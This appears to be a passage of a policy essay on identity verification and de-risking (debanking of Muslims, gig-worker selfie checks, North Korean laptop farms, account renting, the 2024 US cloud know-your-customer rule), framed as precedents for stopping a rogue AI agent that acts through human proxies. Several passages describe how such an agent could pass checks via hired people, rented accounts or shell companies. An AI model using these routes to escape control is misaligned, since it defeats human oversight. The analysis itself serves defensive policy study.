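The gap between Muslims and the general public is too large to be due to chance. Among people who had experienced trouble, Muslims were also more likely to be told that a word in a transaction was a red flag (24%, compared with 4% of the general public) or that the bank restricted international transactions (29%, compared with 2%). These are the reasons one would expect if automated screening for terrorist financing were flagging ordinary payments.

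How the pollsters recruited people is a bigger problem than chance. Pipes, Heckman and Peugh (2022), in *ISPU Muslim Poll Method Summary Report*, state that 516 of the 807 Muslim interviews came from a commercial online panel whose members were not randomly selected, and they warn that margins of error are less meaningful for such a panel. Nearly all the interviews with Jews and the general public used random samples or people recruited from earlier random samples. The other 291 Muslim interviews would make a fairer comparison, but Chouhoud does not report them separately.

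Some respondents also seem to have ticked boxes carelessly. Of the 27% of Muslims who reported trouble, 62% said it had affected a nonprofit's account. That would mean about one in six Muslim adults in the US had experienced trouble with such an account, compared with about one in fifty adults in general. Few people manage a charity's money, so the Muslim figure seems much too high, unless many respondents were thinking of donations they had made.

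Cato suggests that geography rather than faith explains the gap, because banks look more closely at payments to relatives in countries they consider risky. The reasons banks gave respondents fit this explanation well, but the breakdown by birthplace does not. If family abroad were the main cause, immigrants should report the most trouble, but 35% of Muslims born in the US reported challenges, compared with only 12% of those born elsewhere. White Muslims also reported challenges more often (42%) than Arab (14%) or Asian Muslims (6%). Chouhoud allows that people born in the US may be quicker to see an interaction as abnormal. Unreliable answers from the online panel could also produce this pattern.

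The 27% is therefore probably too high, but other evidence suggests the problem is real. In Britain, Middle East Eye's *UK banking services withdrawn from four in 10 Muslim charities* reports a survey by the Muslim Charities Forum in which 68% of charities had difficulty opening an account. HuffPost describes a Muslim business owner, Mojaradi, who said banks had frozen his account several times without warning. He also said some of his students had stopped taking his courses because they believed banks had flagged their payments to the government. Even if they were wrong, the secrecy of suspicion reports would have made it hard to reassure them. Chouhoud calls his evidence "far from dispositive" and recommends studies that do not rely on self-reports.

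### How many closures are political

The order treats debanking mainly as a political choice by banks. Cato argues that the government causes most of it, and distinguishes four kinds.

| Kind of debanking | Cause, according to Cato | One of Cato's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governmental | Officials order or press a bank to close accounts, or make some customers too costly to serve | Operation Choke Point |
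| Operational | The bank decides that an account no longer serves its interests | Closure after repeated overdrafts |
| Political | The bank targets a customer for their political beliefs | Claims by people who lost accounts after the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021 |
| Religious | The bank targets a customer for their religion | Claims by a Christian charity working in Uganda |

Cato considers the last two kinds almost nonexistent and reclassifies most of the well-known claims. For example, the Trump Organization lost more than 300 accounts after the riot, but Trump and his associates also faced civil and criminal investigations, which would worry any bank. The charity in Uganda had not told its bank that one of its accounts belonged to a debt-collection agency. A conservative commentator blamed a payment problem on his political opinions, then announced a day later that a government administrative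 error had caused it.

These corrections are useful, but Cato sometimes has little more evidence for its explanation than the customers had for theirs. Banks may have dropped the Trump Organization because of investigations, dislike of Trump after the riot, or both, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered without the banks' files. Farage's file is valuable because it lets outsiders see the bank's reasoning, which shows both a political and a commercial motive.

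The line between governmental and operational debanking is also unclear. Cato classifies any closure that results from the cost of anti-money-laundering rules as governmental, even if the bank made the decision. It describes the loss of the Somali firms' accounts in 2015 as direct government action. Yet in Cato's own account, the regulator would have let the bank keep these customers if the bank could verify where their money came from and went. The bank decided that verification cost too much, so the bank and the regulator share responsibility for the closures.

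Definitions affect the political category just as much. Bank of America stopped dealing with certain gun manufacturers in 2018, after talking to customers and employees affected by shootings. Cato classes this as an operational choice because the bank was responding to bad publicity and the manufacturers could go elsewhere. Under the 2025 order it might count as politicized debanking, since a lawful business lost services for reasons connected with a political dispute. People who agree on the facts of this case could therefore disagree about whether political debanking is common.

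The main figure supporting Cato's position comes from a Reuters review of 8,361 complaints about closed accounts. Only 35 of them, or 0.4%, contained the words "politics", "religion", "conservative" or "Christian". But customers can complain of a political motive only if they suspect one, and closure notices seldom give them much information about the bank's reasons. The four words, as Cato lists them, also omit "Muslim", so the count might miss a complaint from someone like Mojaradi. On the other hand, some of the 35 customers may have been wrong about why their bank closed their accounts.

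Banks probably still rarely close accounts solely because of a customer's party or faith. The OCC had legal powers, a presidential order to look for such closures and more than a year to search, and the clearest examples it found involved a small number of merchants. But "almost nonexistent" now looks slightly too strong, and the rarity of these closures does little to help a gun shop or a Muslim charity that a bank considers too risky for other reasons.

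### Who decides which customers are risky

Officials who can press banks to drop criminals can also press them to drop lawful customers they dislike. In 2018 Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, told banks and insurers to review their ties to the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main US gun-rights group. Insurers admitted that some NRA-endorsed insurance broke state law, so her department had a legitimate case against it, but the NRA said she used her regulatory power to punish its advocacy. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA had plausibly alleged a free-speech violation, because officials may enforce insurance law but may not coerce companies into cutting off a group for its opinions.

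According to Cato, the FDIC sent banks confidential letters asking them to "pause" activity related to cryptocurrency, but gave no date for resuming and did not follow up. In practice, this ended the activity. Because the letters were confidential, the affected companies could not easily challenge them. The FDIC had some reason to worry about an industry with a history of fraud, but if it had issued a public rule, it would have had to state that reason and let the companies respond.

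The 2025 order gives officials power to press banks to keep customers. A regulator may consider a bank's record on debanking when the bank applies for a licence, and it can refer a bank to the Justice Department. This protects customers whom banks would otherwise drop unfairly, but it could also make a bank reluctant to close the account of a suspicious customer with powerful political friends. The April 2026 rule on reputation risk is a safer reform because it limits what regulators themselves may do, although a later administration could repeal it. Cato therefore wants Congress to put the ban into law and require officials who ask a bank to drop a customer to put the request and its legal grounds in writing.

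Someone would have to write a similar list for a check on AI proxies. An official could reasonably tell gig platforms to watch for jobs that involve opening bank accounts for strangers. The official might also list photographing government buildings and delivering supplies to a crowd, since a rogue agent could want either. Journalists and protest organisers pay people for both kinds of job, and a platform that wanted to avoid trouble would probably drop these customers without checking who they were.

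## Identity checks on gig and freelance workers

Some gig apps check a document at sign-up and also ask for a selfie before a shift, to confirm that the worker is the person who passed the first check. An AI proxy could pass both checks honestly. Selfie checks work better against people who borrow or rent an account, but they also lock some workers out of their own accounts.

### How a selfie check works

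The software turns the live photo and the stored photo into lists of numbers and compares the lists to get a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the app treats both photos as showing the same person. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests such software, says the system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy.

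The software can make a wrongful rejection, or false non-match, when two photos of the same person score below the threshold, and a wrongful acceptance, or false match, when photos of two different people reach it. Suppose a platform sets its threshold at 70. A courier usually scores 90 against her stored photo, but on a dark morning she scores 66 and can't start work. Her cousin, who sometimes borrows her phone, scores 68. Any threshold low enough to let the courier in that morning would also let her cousin in.

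Small error rates add up when an app checks often. If a check wrongly rejects a worker 0.5% of the time (an invented figure), a courier checked once per shift for 250 shifts a year has about a 71% chance of at least one wrongful rejection. That matters little if she can take another photo and pass. But errors often recur, because a bad stored photo or a camera that captures her skin tone poorly affects every attempt. Repeated failures then look more suspicious than they should, since three in a row would happen only about once in 8 million tries if the errors were independent. A platform that removes people after repeated failures may therefore remove the workers for whom its check works worst.

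Error rates also differ between groups. Grother gives false-match rates for a 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics, at a threshold that should produce about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. The table shows how often the software would match two different people of the same sex, age group and country of birth.

| Group | False-match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
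| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

The false match rate for the Nigerian women is more than 200 times the rate for the Polish men. A false match in a selfie check makes it easier for somebody else to use the account, so these women have less protection against impostors. The higher rate does not mean that the software locks them out of their accounts.

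False matches do hurt honest workers when a platform searches all its stored faces for people with more than one account. Grother gives a formula for the chance that such a search wrongly matches a new person with somebody already in the database:

chance of a wrong match = 1 − (1 − false-match rate)^(number of stored faces)

If a platform compares each new worker's face with 50,000 stored faces, at a false-match rate of one in a million per comparison, an honest worker has about a 5% chance of matching someone else. The platform would wrongly suspect about 49 of every 1,000 honest new workers of having a second account. Database owners usually raise the match threshold as they add faces, and some algorithms do not follow the formula behind this estimate. But a platform that leaves its threshold unchanged will have this problem, and it will be worse for groups with high false-match rates.

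Wrongful rejections depend strongly on image quality, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. Poor lighting can raise the rate for people with dark skin, and a badly angled camera can do the same for very tall or short people. False matches, however, vary between groups even when the photos are excellent. NIST measures wrongful rejections by comparing airport entry photos with good portraits, so its results are only a rough guide to selfies that couriers take outside in the rain.

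Age also affects accuracy, especially when the stored photo is old. In searches of border photos, one 2024 algorithm worked best on people aged 30 to 60. Ten years after the first photo, it missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males first photographed as young teenagers. Among adults, it missed women more often than men. A selfie check compares only two photos, usually taken closer together, so its miss rates should be much lower.

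Better software reduces wrongful rejections. Grother shows two photos of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, that two algorithms from 2014 failed to match but two from 2024 and 2025 matched easily. A platform that keeps old software will probably reject more of its workers than necessary.

### Pa Edrissa Manjang and Uber Eats

Pa Edrissa Manjang, who is Black, began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. According to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, the app did not regularly prompt him for selfies at first, but the checks, which used Microsoft software, became more frequent. In 2021 Uber told him that after "careful consideration" it would remove his account because of "continued mismatches".

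Uber had good reason to worry about people using other workers' accounts. In November 2019 Transport for London, which licenses private-hire firms there, refused to renew Uber's licence after unauthorised drivers had put their own photos on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Law360's *Uber Payout Offers Employer Lessons On Mitigating Bias* reports that Uber introduced its face check to meet UK licensing requirements. That explains the check on drivers better than the check on couriers, who deliver meals and need no private-hire licence.

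Manjang brought a claim in October 2021 for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation, as Moss (2024) recounts in *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim*. Uber asked the employment tribunal to throw it out, but the judge refused in 2022 and largely confirmed that decision in September 2023. The parties settled for an undisclosed sum in March 2024, before a final hearing due that November, and Manjang went back to delivering for Uber Eats.

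The case settled before the tribunal had tested whether the software was racially biased, as BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024) points out. Moss calls the technology "ethnically-biased", but no court had found that it was. Bias is plausible, since Microsoft had previously admitted that its face recognition worked less well for ethnic minorities, but a bad stored photo could also explain one man's repeated failures. To tell these explanations apart, the tribunal would have needed to know how often Uber's check rejected genuine workers of different ethnicities.

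The tribunal also did not decide whether Uber's human review was good enough. Uber told BBC News that its check included "robust human review", so that no one's livelihood depended on software alone. But comparing photos of strangers is hard, and Grother considers software far better at it than people, especially people who are tired, untrained, rushed or looking at faces from an unfamiliar group. A reviewer who sees only the same two photos may therefore add little, while one who can phone the worker or ask for a better photo is much more likely to notice a mistake.

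The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* says that Manjang had continuous difficulties with the checks. The commission and the App Drivers and Couriers Union helped fund his case. The union argued that the number of selfies Uber had demanded amounted to racial harassment, a claim the settlement also left undecided. The commission's chair, Baroness Falkner, objected that Uber had not told Manjang it was removing him or given him a clear and effective way to challenge the technology. Her objection holds even if the software was unbiased, because any selfie check will sometimes reject the right person.

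Couriers elsewhere have described similar problems. In *USA*, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of complaints by migrant delivery workers, some workers said they lost their accounts when face recognition failed after they changed their appearance. A related minimum-wage lawsuit ended in a $5.2 million settlement with three delivery companies, but nobody in that case decided whether the face checks were accurate.

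### What deactivated workers report

Most of the evidence about deactivation comes from surveys by groups that campaign for drivers or for workers' rights. These surveys cover deactivations for any reason, and in the California survey the most common reason was a customer complaint, so the surveys are better evidence of what deactivation does to people than of how often selfie checks fail.

The drivers' group Rideshare Drivers United and the civil-rights organisation Asian Law Caucus surveyed 810 current and former Uber and Lyft drivers in California between April and July 2022 for the group's report, *Fired by An App* (2023). Two-thirds had lost access to their accounts, temporarily or permanently. Of the deactivated drivers, 30% said the companies had given no reason. Only 10% of deactivated drivers at each company had appealed successfully.

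Of the deactivated drivers, 18% said they had lost their car and 12% said they had lost their home, or roughly 95 and 65 people. Those who had driven for Uber averaged 44.5 hours a week on the app, so deactivation could easily cost them a full-time income. Some may already have been in financial trouble, and the survey cannot show how many would have lost their homes anyway.

The organisers distributed the survey to the group's members and their contacts, and advertised it on Facebook. They acknowledge that people who wanted to document a deactivation may have been more likely to take part. If deactivated drivers were three times as likely as others to answer, a true deactivation rate of 40% would appear as 67%.

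Self-selection is less of a problem for comparisons within the survey, though it can still distort them. Deactivation was reported by 69% of drivers of colour and 57% of white drivers, and by 86% of drivers who spoke no English and 61% of fluent speakers. Customer prejudice could explain some of these differences, and drivers who cannot read an appeal form will find it harder to answer a complaint. Longer hours could also contribute, because drivers who take more passengers have more chances to receive a complaint.

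Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) reports a 2023 survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, 40 of whom had been deactivated at least once. Nearly half of these 40 said the platform eventually cleared them of wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch warns that the sample was not random and that the results do not apply to other workers. The finding rests on fewer than 20 people, but it shows that platforms sometimes deactivate workers whom they later clear.

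The share of workers cleared is not quite the same as the share who were innocent, because some innocent workers never appeal and a platform might restore a guilty one for lack of proof. The gap between "nearly half" in Texas and 10% in California may come largely from differences in the questions asked. A worker whose suspension ends after an investigation has been cleared, but might not describe this as winning an appeal.

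Human Rights Watch put the Texas workers' median pay at $5.12 an hour, after subtracting expenses and the value of benefits an employer would normally provide. At that rate, a two-week suspension from a 40-hour week costs about $410. The cash loss would probably be larger, because car payments continue and the hourly figure deducts the value of missing benefits, which was never a cash expense. Even $410 is a lot for these workers, 44 of whom said they could not cover a $400 emergency, so a worker who is cleared after two weeks may still be unable to pay the rent.

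A New York survey has a stronger selection problem because it covered deactivated drivers, few of whom would be expected to have got their jobs back. Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers* reports that more than two-thirds of the 341 deactivated Uber and Lyft drivers surveyed said they had no notice. Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* says nearly all had tried to appeal, but more than 90% were permanently locked out. The Independent Drivers Guild, which helped Uber set up its appeals panel and receives some of its money from Uber, questioned the survey and said it had helped thousands of drivers return to work, many within a week. Both sides could be describing their own members accurately.

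*Driven Out By AI*, Action Center on Race and the Economy's survey of 727 deactivated drivers across the United States, also describes a broken appeals process, but it has the same difficulty. Uber, by contrast, names problems with background checks as the most common cause of lost access and calls its review process "human-led" in Entrepreneur's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Are Getting Kicked Off Their Driver Apps Spontaneously*. The companies could settle much of this disagreement by publishing how many workers they deactivate for each reason and how many they later reinstate.

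### Right-to-work checks in Britain

Governments can also require platforms to check workers. British employers have long had to confirm that new employees may legally work in the country. They can examine documents by hand, pay an identity service or use the Home Office's website, according to Weightmans' *Extending right to work checks to the UK's gig economy*. They must keep copies and check again if someone's permission is due to expire. These rules did not cover many couriers because platforms treated them as self-employed.

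The Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 closed this gap. Section 48 covers self-employed contractors and people who find customers through online matching platforms (Lewis Silkin, *Expanded illegal working regime now on the statute book*, 2025). It applies from October 1, 2026, under new regulations (BTO, *Right to work checks*, 2026). The law firm Irwin Mitchell considers it one of the most significant changes since the system of fines began in 2008 (*Expansion of Right to Work Checks*, 2026).

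In a statement published by EIN, an immigration-law information service, the government says illegal work encourages illegal migration, undercuts honest businesses and exposes vulnerable people to exploitation. The last two reasons are partly convincing, since a rider without permission to work can hardly complain to the authorities about low pay. But losing the job will not relieve that rider's poverty, and some riders will move to employers who avoid checks.

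Since 2024, a British employer has faced a fine of up to £45,000 for each illegal worker on a first breach and up to £60,000 on a repeat. An employer who carries out the check properly has a legal defence against the fine, even if the worker later turns out to have no permission to work. This defence should make platforms much more willing to keep foreign workers whose papers are in order. Without it, platforms might refuse any worker with unusual papers, for the same reason that banks dropped money-transfer firms. A bank that has checked a money-transfer firm has no comparable guarantee.

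The extension is less helpful to people who have a right to work but cannot easily prove it. In the Windrush scandal, which became public in 2018, people who had lived legally in Britain since childhood lost jobs because they could not document their status. The extension could cause similar mistakes in gig work, where new workers often sign up by phone and may never meet anyone who can look at an old letter or an unusual certificate. It is too soon to measure how many people the extension has excluded.

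The law could also lead to more selfie checks. Self-employed couriers with permission to work have often been legally able to send substitutes, whom a document check on the account holder would miss. The draft code of practice therefore sets out specific measures for substitutes and online matching services, according to DLA Piper's *Right to work compliance expands beyond employees* (2026). A platform that wants to know who is making the deliveries has to keep checking, and each check is another chance to reject someone like Manjang.

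Companies further up a chain of contracts are also legally responsible, according to Brightmine's *Expanded right to work checks regime*. A retailer that hires a delivery firm may ask for proof that the firm has checked its riders, and copies of the same passport could end up with several companies. DLA Piper notes that the changes are not meant to alter employment law, so couriers take on the burden of checks, as employees do, without gaining employees' protection against unfair dismissal.

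### North Korean workers in American jobs

North Korea's use of remote IT workers is probably the closest precedent for a rogue AI agent acting through people. In 2022 the US government warned that thousands of skilled North Koreans, many of them in China or Russia, were taking remote jobs while posing as people of other nationalities. Much of their pay went to the North Korean government, which is under sanctions because of its weapons programmes.

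Such a worker typically applies under the name of a real American. The employer sends a laptop to a US address, where a helper connects it to the internet and lets the worker control it from abroad. To the employer, the worker appears to be an American logging in from an American home. Investigators call a house that hosts many of these computers a "laptop farm". The supposed employee is a front for two hidden principals, the worker and the government behind the worker.

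US prosecutions give some idea of the scale. Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona, helped North Koreans get jobs at more than 300 US companies. The scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million, according to the Justice Department. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. A month earlier, the department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. In one case announced that day, workers had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies.

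In November 2025 the department announced five more guilty pleas in schemes that had affected over 136 US companies. Adding these figures together could count the same company more than once, since it may appear in several cases. The figures also leave out workers who haven't been caught, so they show that the problem is serious but not what share of remote applicants are North Korean.

Some of the Americans in these cases were victims of identity theft, who could face tax demands on wages they had never received. Others knowingly hosted laptops. Three of the men who pleaded guilty in November 2025 had let foreign workers use their identities and had kept the employers' laptops at home. Two of them took drug tests on the workers' behalf. One of the three, a serving soldier at the time, received at least $51,000, while the other two received less than $5,000 each.

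An identity check can stop a worker who uses a stolen name if the employer compares the applicant's face with a genuine document. It is nearly useless when a willing American stands in for the worker, showing his own passport and taking the drug test himself. An AI agent that hired such a person could pass the check the same way. The job might even be easier for the agent than for a North Korean worker, since it could work without sleep and would have no foreign accent to raise suspicion.

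Employers have also found that ordinary hiring checks can miss stolen identities. In July 2024 the security company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. The applicant had passed four video interviews and a background check, which found nothing wrong because the stolen identity belonged to a real person. The company noticed only when its monitoring detected that the new employee's laptop had begun to load malicious software.

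In January 2025 the FBI advised companies to verify remote workers' identities during interviews, at hiring and throughout their employment. It suggested asking applicants for details about where they live or studied, checking whether applicants share contact information, and doing as much of the hiring as possible in person. Meeting in person is a strong check against a worker in China, but not against an American willing to act as a proxy.

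These steps could also shut out honest people. A disabled applicant who needs remote work may be unable to travel to an interview, and someone who has recently moved may want the laptop sent to an address that is not on their driving licence. A recruiter who has read about North Korean workers may become suspicious of any applicant with an East Asian face or an accent. US law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, but an applicant who never hears back would find discrimination very hard to prove.

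Nobody appears to have measured how many legitimate applicants these checks have turned away. If few applicants are North Korean, even an accurate screen can flag mostly honest people. Suppose 10 of 10,000 applications come from North Koreans, and a screen flags 90% of those and 2% of the others. It will flag 9 North Koreans and about 200 honest applicants, so only about 4% of its flags will be right. An employer who phones everyone flagged can correct most of the mistakes, but one with plenty of other candidates may reject everyone flagged without calling.

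### Renting a verified account

People also lend and rent verified accounts for reasons unrelated to sanctions. AlgorithmWatch found that the trade in data-work accounts exists largely because platforms pay much more in rich countries than in poor ones. A resident of a rich country passes the identity check, and someone in a poorer country does the work for part of the pay. One worker in Kenya told the reporters that the owner of a Canadian account let him keep half.

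The arrangement is risky for the person who does the work. The platform pays the account's owner, who can keep the money, and the worker cannot complain because they are not supposed to be there. Some sellers have no account to sell. One took a total of $100 from a reporter, asked for another $50 and never delivered. Another person told the reporters that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If true, behaviour monitoring catches some of the trade, though someone had evidently been able to open the accounts. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and monitors accounts for fraud, but did not directly say whether it could be certain who does the work.

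People who rent or borrow accounts do not always have criminal intent. Families share accounts, and a gig-work specialist told AlgorithmWatch that undocumented migrants in particular borrow them from drivers and couriers, sometimes from friends who charge nothing. The specialist believed the practice was widespread among delivery riders in Britain. A customer may reasonably want to know who is coming to the door, but a rider who delivers food on a friend's account is a very different problem from a foreign government with access to a company's computer network.

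Selfie checks can work fairly well against this kind of renting because it may be common. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 couriers working on a given day are using someone else's account. A check that stops 95% of them and wrongly rejects 0.5% of the other couriers will stop 475 renters and about 250 genuine account holders, so about two-thirds of the people it rejects will be renters. The same check would stop hardly any AI proxies, because most would be using their own accounts.

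Honest workers bear much of the burden of these checks, because they have to take the selfies and a few lose income when the software wrongly rejects them. Stricter checks also make verified accounts scarcer, so owners who rent them out can demand a larger share of the renter's earnings. An AI agent with money could pay that higher price more easily than a migrant courier could. Wrongful rejections may lead more couriers to rent accounts, because a courier who is removed by mistake and cannot get an answer to an appeal still has bills to pay and may know someone with a working account.

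## Identity checks on customers of cloud computing and AI services

An AI agent operating outside its developer's control needs a computer to run on, which someone has to pay for. Cloud providers rent out servers within minutes, often to customers they know only by an email address and a card number. The models tested in RepliBench could rent servers but failed an identity check, so requiring one at cloud providers might stop an agent that has no human helper. The US government drafted such a requirement in detail, and some AI companies have since adopted their own checks.

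### The rule of January 2024

The most detailed plan is a rule that the US Department of Commerce proposed in 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. It was a response to foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators can find out who they are. It covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software of their choice.

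Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, email address, phone number and payment details, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet. It would then have had to verify the customer's identity, through documents or other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. If the customer was a company, the provider would have had to do the same for each beneficial owner, meaning an individual who owns at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it.

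The provider would also have logged the IP address, date and time of each visit to the account, and kept these records for two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. The department left out national identification numbers because comments on an earlier notice had convinced it that verifying them would be too burdensome.

The department expected some legitimate customers to fail the check. Providers would have needed a redress procedure, and could have let people use a restricted account while verification continued. They would also have reported to the department each year how often they could not verify a customer. Bank supervisors still largely lack such figures, though the department's figures would have missed people who gave up before finishing sign-up.

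The rule would also have given providers 15 days to report any foreign customer they knew was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's identity and payment details, the estimated amount of computation, the dates of the training run and the measures protecting the finished model from theft. A provider would have counted as knowing if it was aware of a high probability that such training was happening, so it could not have escaped the duty by avoiding the question. The duty would also have covered training "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person. An American company that trained a model for a hidden foreign client would therefore have been the kind of intermediary the rule was meant to expose.

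The commerce secretary would also have gained the power to bar a particular foreign customer with a pattern of malicious use. The secretary could also have barred a whole country if "any significant number" of people there obtained American cloud services for malicious purposes or offered services that others used that way. A country-wide ban would in effect have been de-risking by government order, since a student who rented a small server for her coursework could have lost it because of what strangers had done.

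The secretary would have had to consult other agencies, consider the effect on legitimate business and publish the reasons for a ban. The ban would have expired after 365 days unless renewed, and providers would have had 180 days to comply. These safeguards are much better than those in the FDIC's confidential letters about cryptocurrency, but published reasons would not have helped the student much if they were about her country rather than her.

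### Proving that a customer is not foreign

The rule exempted accounts that belonged entirely to Americans, but a provider cannot apply the exemption until it knows which customers are American. If 95 of its next 100 customers are American, it still has to ask all 100 for information to find the five foreigners, and it must exercise "reasonable due diligence" about anyone who claims to be American.

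The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital-rights group, argued that this would effectively make providers demand documents from Americans, and that only a few documents would suffice, such as a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate. A driver's licence would not be enough, because foreign visitors can get one too. The group expected many providers to keep copies to satisfy auditors, which would particularly endanger journalists and dissidents. It asked the department to specify acceptable evidence and to require providers to destroy the documents promptly after verification.

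This reading is probably too strict about which documents would work. The proposed definition of a US person included "any person located in the United States", so a foreign student in Ohio would have counted, and an Ohio licence with a matching billing address would have been decent evidence. But a hacker can fake an American location fairly easily, and providers would have faced a maximum civil penalty of at least $250,000 per violation, so a cautious provider might well have asked for a passport anyway. The department itself was unsure, since it asked the public whether the information it wanted providers to collect would be enough to tell foreign customers from others.

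The exemption would also have left a large gap in any defence against AI proxies. Once a provider had verified that a customer and all its owners were American, the rule's other duties would not have applied to the account, so an American who rented a server for an AI agent would have faced only that check. Because a beneficial owner had to be an individual, an agent that controlled a shell company would not have appeared on the company's list of owners. The department was not trying to catch AI agents, but a rule meant to do so would have to examine Americans as closely as foreigners, which would burden far more people.

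### Small hosts and proxy services

The definition of a cloud service was broad enough to include free trials. The department said it would also cover proxy services, content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their readers, and domain name resolution, which translates a website's name into a numerical address. A proxy in this technical sense is a server that relays a person's internet traffic, so that websites see the server's address instead of the person's. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, a law firm's note to clients, Slack, Duffy and colleagues highlighted that the department itself called the definition "expansive".

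Many people use proxy services to stay anonymous. A reader in a country that censors the news might use an American proxy service to reach a blocked website. The rule could have required the service to collect that reader's legal name and record each visit to the account. The reader might reasonably decide that the news was not worth the risk, even if the service protected its records well.

The department estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 providers. The lower figure is a core group of cloud companies. The higher one adds every American telecommunications reseller that the Census Bureau counted in 2020, about 99% of which had 500 or fewer employees. The department thought most of these resellers did not resell cloud services. Neither figure is a count of affected providers, and even the higher one might miss small web hosts and proxy services that the Census Bureau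 classifies elsewhere.

The estimated total cost was between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. The department's assumptions suggest that small providers would have had the most trouble. By its lowest estimates, a provider would have spent about $8,100 a year learning the rule, writing and updating its procedures, and certifying them, however few customers it had. Each new account subject to the rule would have cost another $39, mainly for about 20 minutes of a manager's time.

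cost per new account = $39 + ($8,100 / number of new accounts)

The cost is about $47 per account for a host that opens 1,000 new foreign accounts a year, and about $850 per account for one that opens ten. If the smaller host charges $10 a month for a server, it would take in only $120 a year from a customer who cost it $850. Refusing foreigners would save the host the verification and two years of record-keeping, so some hosts would probably have done it, though they would still have had to pay for a way to recognise foreigners.

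### What the public comments said

Most objections came from groups that shared the department's aim of stopping foreign hackers but disliked its method. The Center for Democracy & Technology had a strong legal objection to the AI reports. Under the Stored Communications Act, the government generally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to make a cloud provider hand over customer records. The rule would have required providers to report much of the same information routinely. A former intelligence official and a former Justice Department official had made the same argument in the online publication *Lawfare*.

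The group also thought that almost any large AI model could "potentially" help with a cyberattack, if only by writing convincing emails. On that reading, the government would have had a file on nearly every foreign customer who trained a large model. The worry was reasonable at the time, but the department planned to publish technical conditions defining which models counted. Setting a high threshold would have resolved much of this objection, though not the one about warrants.

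The group considered the two-year retention period for foreign customers disproportionate because it applied to all of them, not just suspects. A store of names, card numbers and login times would also attract the kind of hackers the rule was meant to stop. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) also raised concerns about collecting and disclosing user information. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) warned of a threat to free speech online. For example, someone who publishes an anonymous blog on a rented server may stop if the host must keep a record of their name.

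Business groups focused on cost and effectiveness. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called know-your-customer checks costly, especially for small businesses, and "ineffective at reducing abuse of IaaS at scale". It wanted the government to revise or withdraw the executive order behind the checks and to encourage good security practice. The i2Coalition, a trade group for hosting and network companies, asked in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about their AI models. Relying on these statements would be cheap and would spare customers an inspection of their work, but a customer with something to hide could lie.

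A good economic argument supports some kind of check. The International Center for Law & Economics, commenting on the department's earlier notice of 2021, noted that a provider may not bear the costs its anonymous customers impose on other people. A host earns a few dollars from a server used in an attack, while the victim might lose millions, so the host has too little reason to check who its customers are. The center suggested that the government consider broader rules for identifying business customers in particular. Such rules could leave anonymous bloggers alone, but would miss an AI proxy who rents a server as a private individual.

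The department had received 21 comments on the 2021 notice and replied to them in the proposal. Some commenters doubted that identity checks would stop skilled attackers, and others expected foreign customers to leave for foreign providers. The department responded mainly by making the proposed rules flexible. Providers could design their own procedures, and resellers could adopt those of the company whose services they sold.

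The rule did not exempt small firms, on the grounds that attackers could use even a small provider to threaten the whole network. This is fairly convincing, because an exempt host would be an obvious place for attackers to go. But foreign hosts would be an obvious choice too, and the rule mostly did not cover them. Even the foreign subsidiaries of American providers did not count as American providers. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that foreign customers who left American providers might end up with less secure services, which could increase malicious use.

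The department also admitted that it lacked the data to value the rule's benefits. It had good reason to think attacks were expensive, but it had no estimate of how many the checks would prevent. The rule would easily justify its annual cost of $172 million if it stopped one catastrophic attack a year, but the money would be wasted if nearly every attacker used a stolen identity.

Providers could have gained an exemption from the identity checks by running an approved programme to detect and deter abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST submits comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s proposed regulation* describes a study of how such programmes could work, including through a consortium of providers. Under such a programme, a provider would watch accounts for warning signs, which would suit the problem of AI proxies better than a passport check but would not necessarily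 be better for privacy. When deciding whether to grant an exemption, the department would have considered how far a provider voluntarily cooperated with law enforcement, which could encourage providers to hand over more than the law requires.

### The rule in late 2026

The department seems never to have finished the rule. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry on a site that follows federal regulations, lists no final version of it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy based on a copy from March 2025, also lists it as proposed but not enacted. Formal replies to the 2024 comments would normally accompany a final rule, so without one the department has had no occasion to give them.

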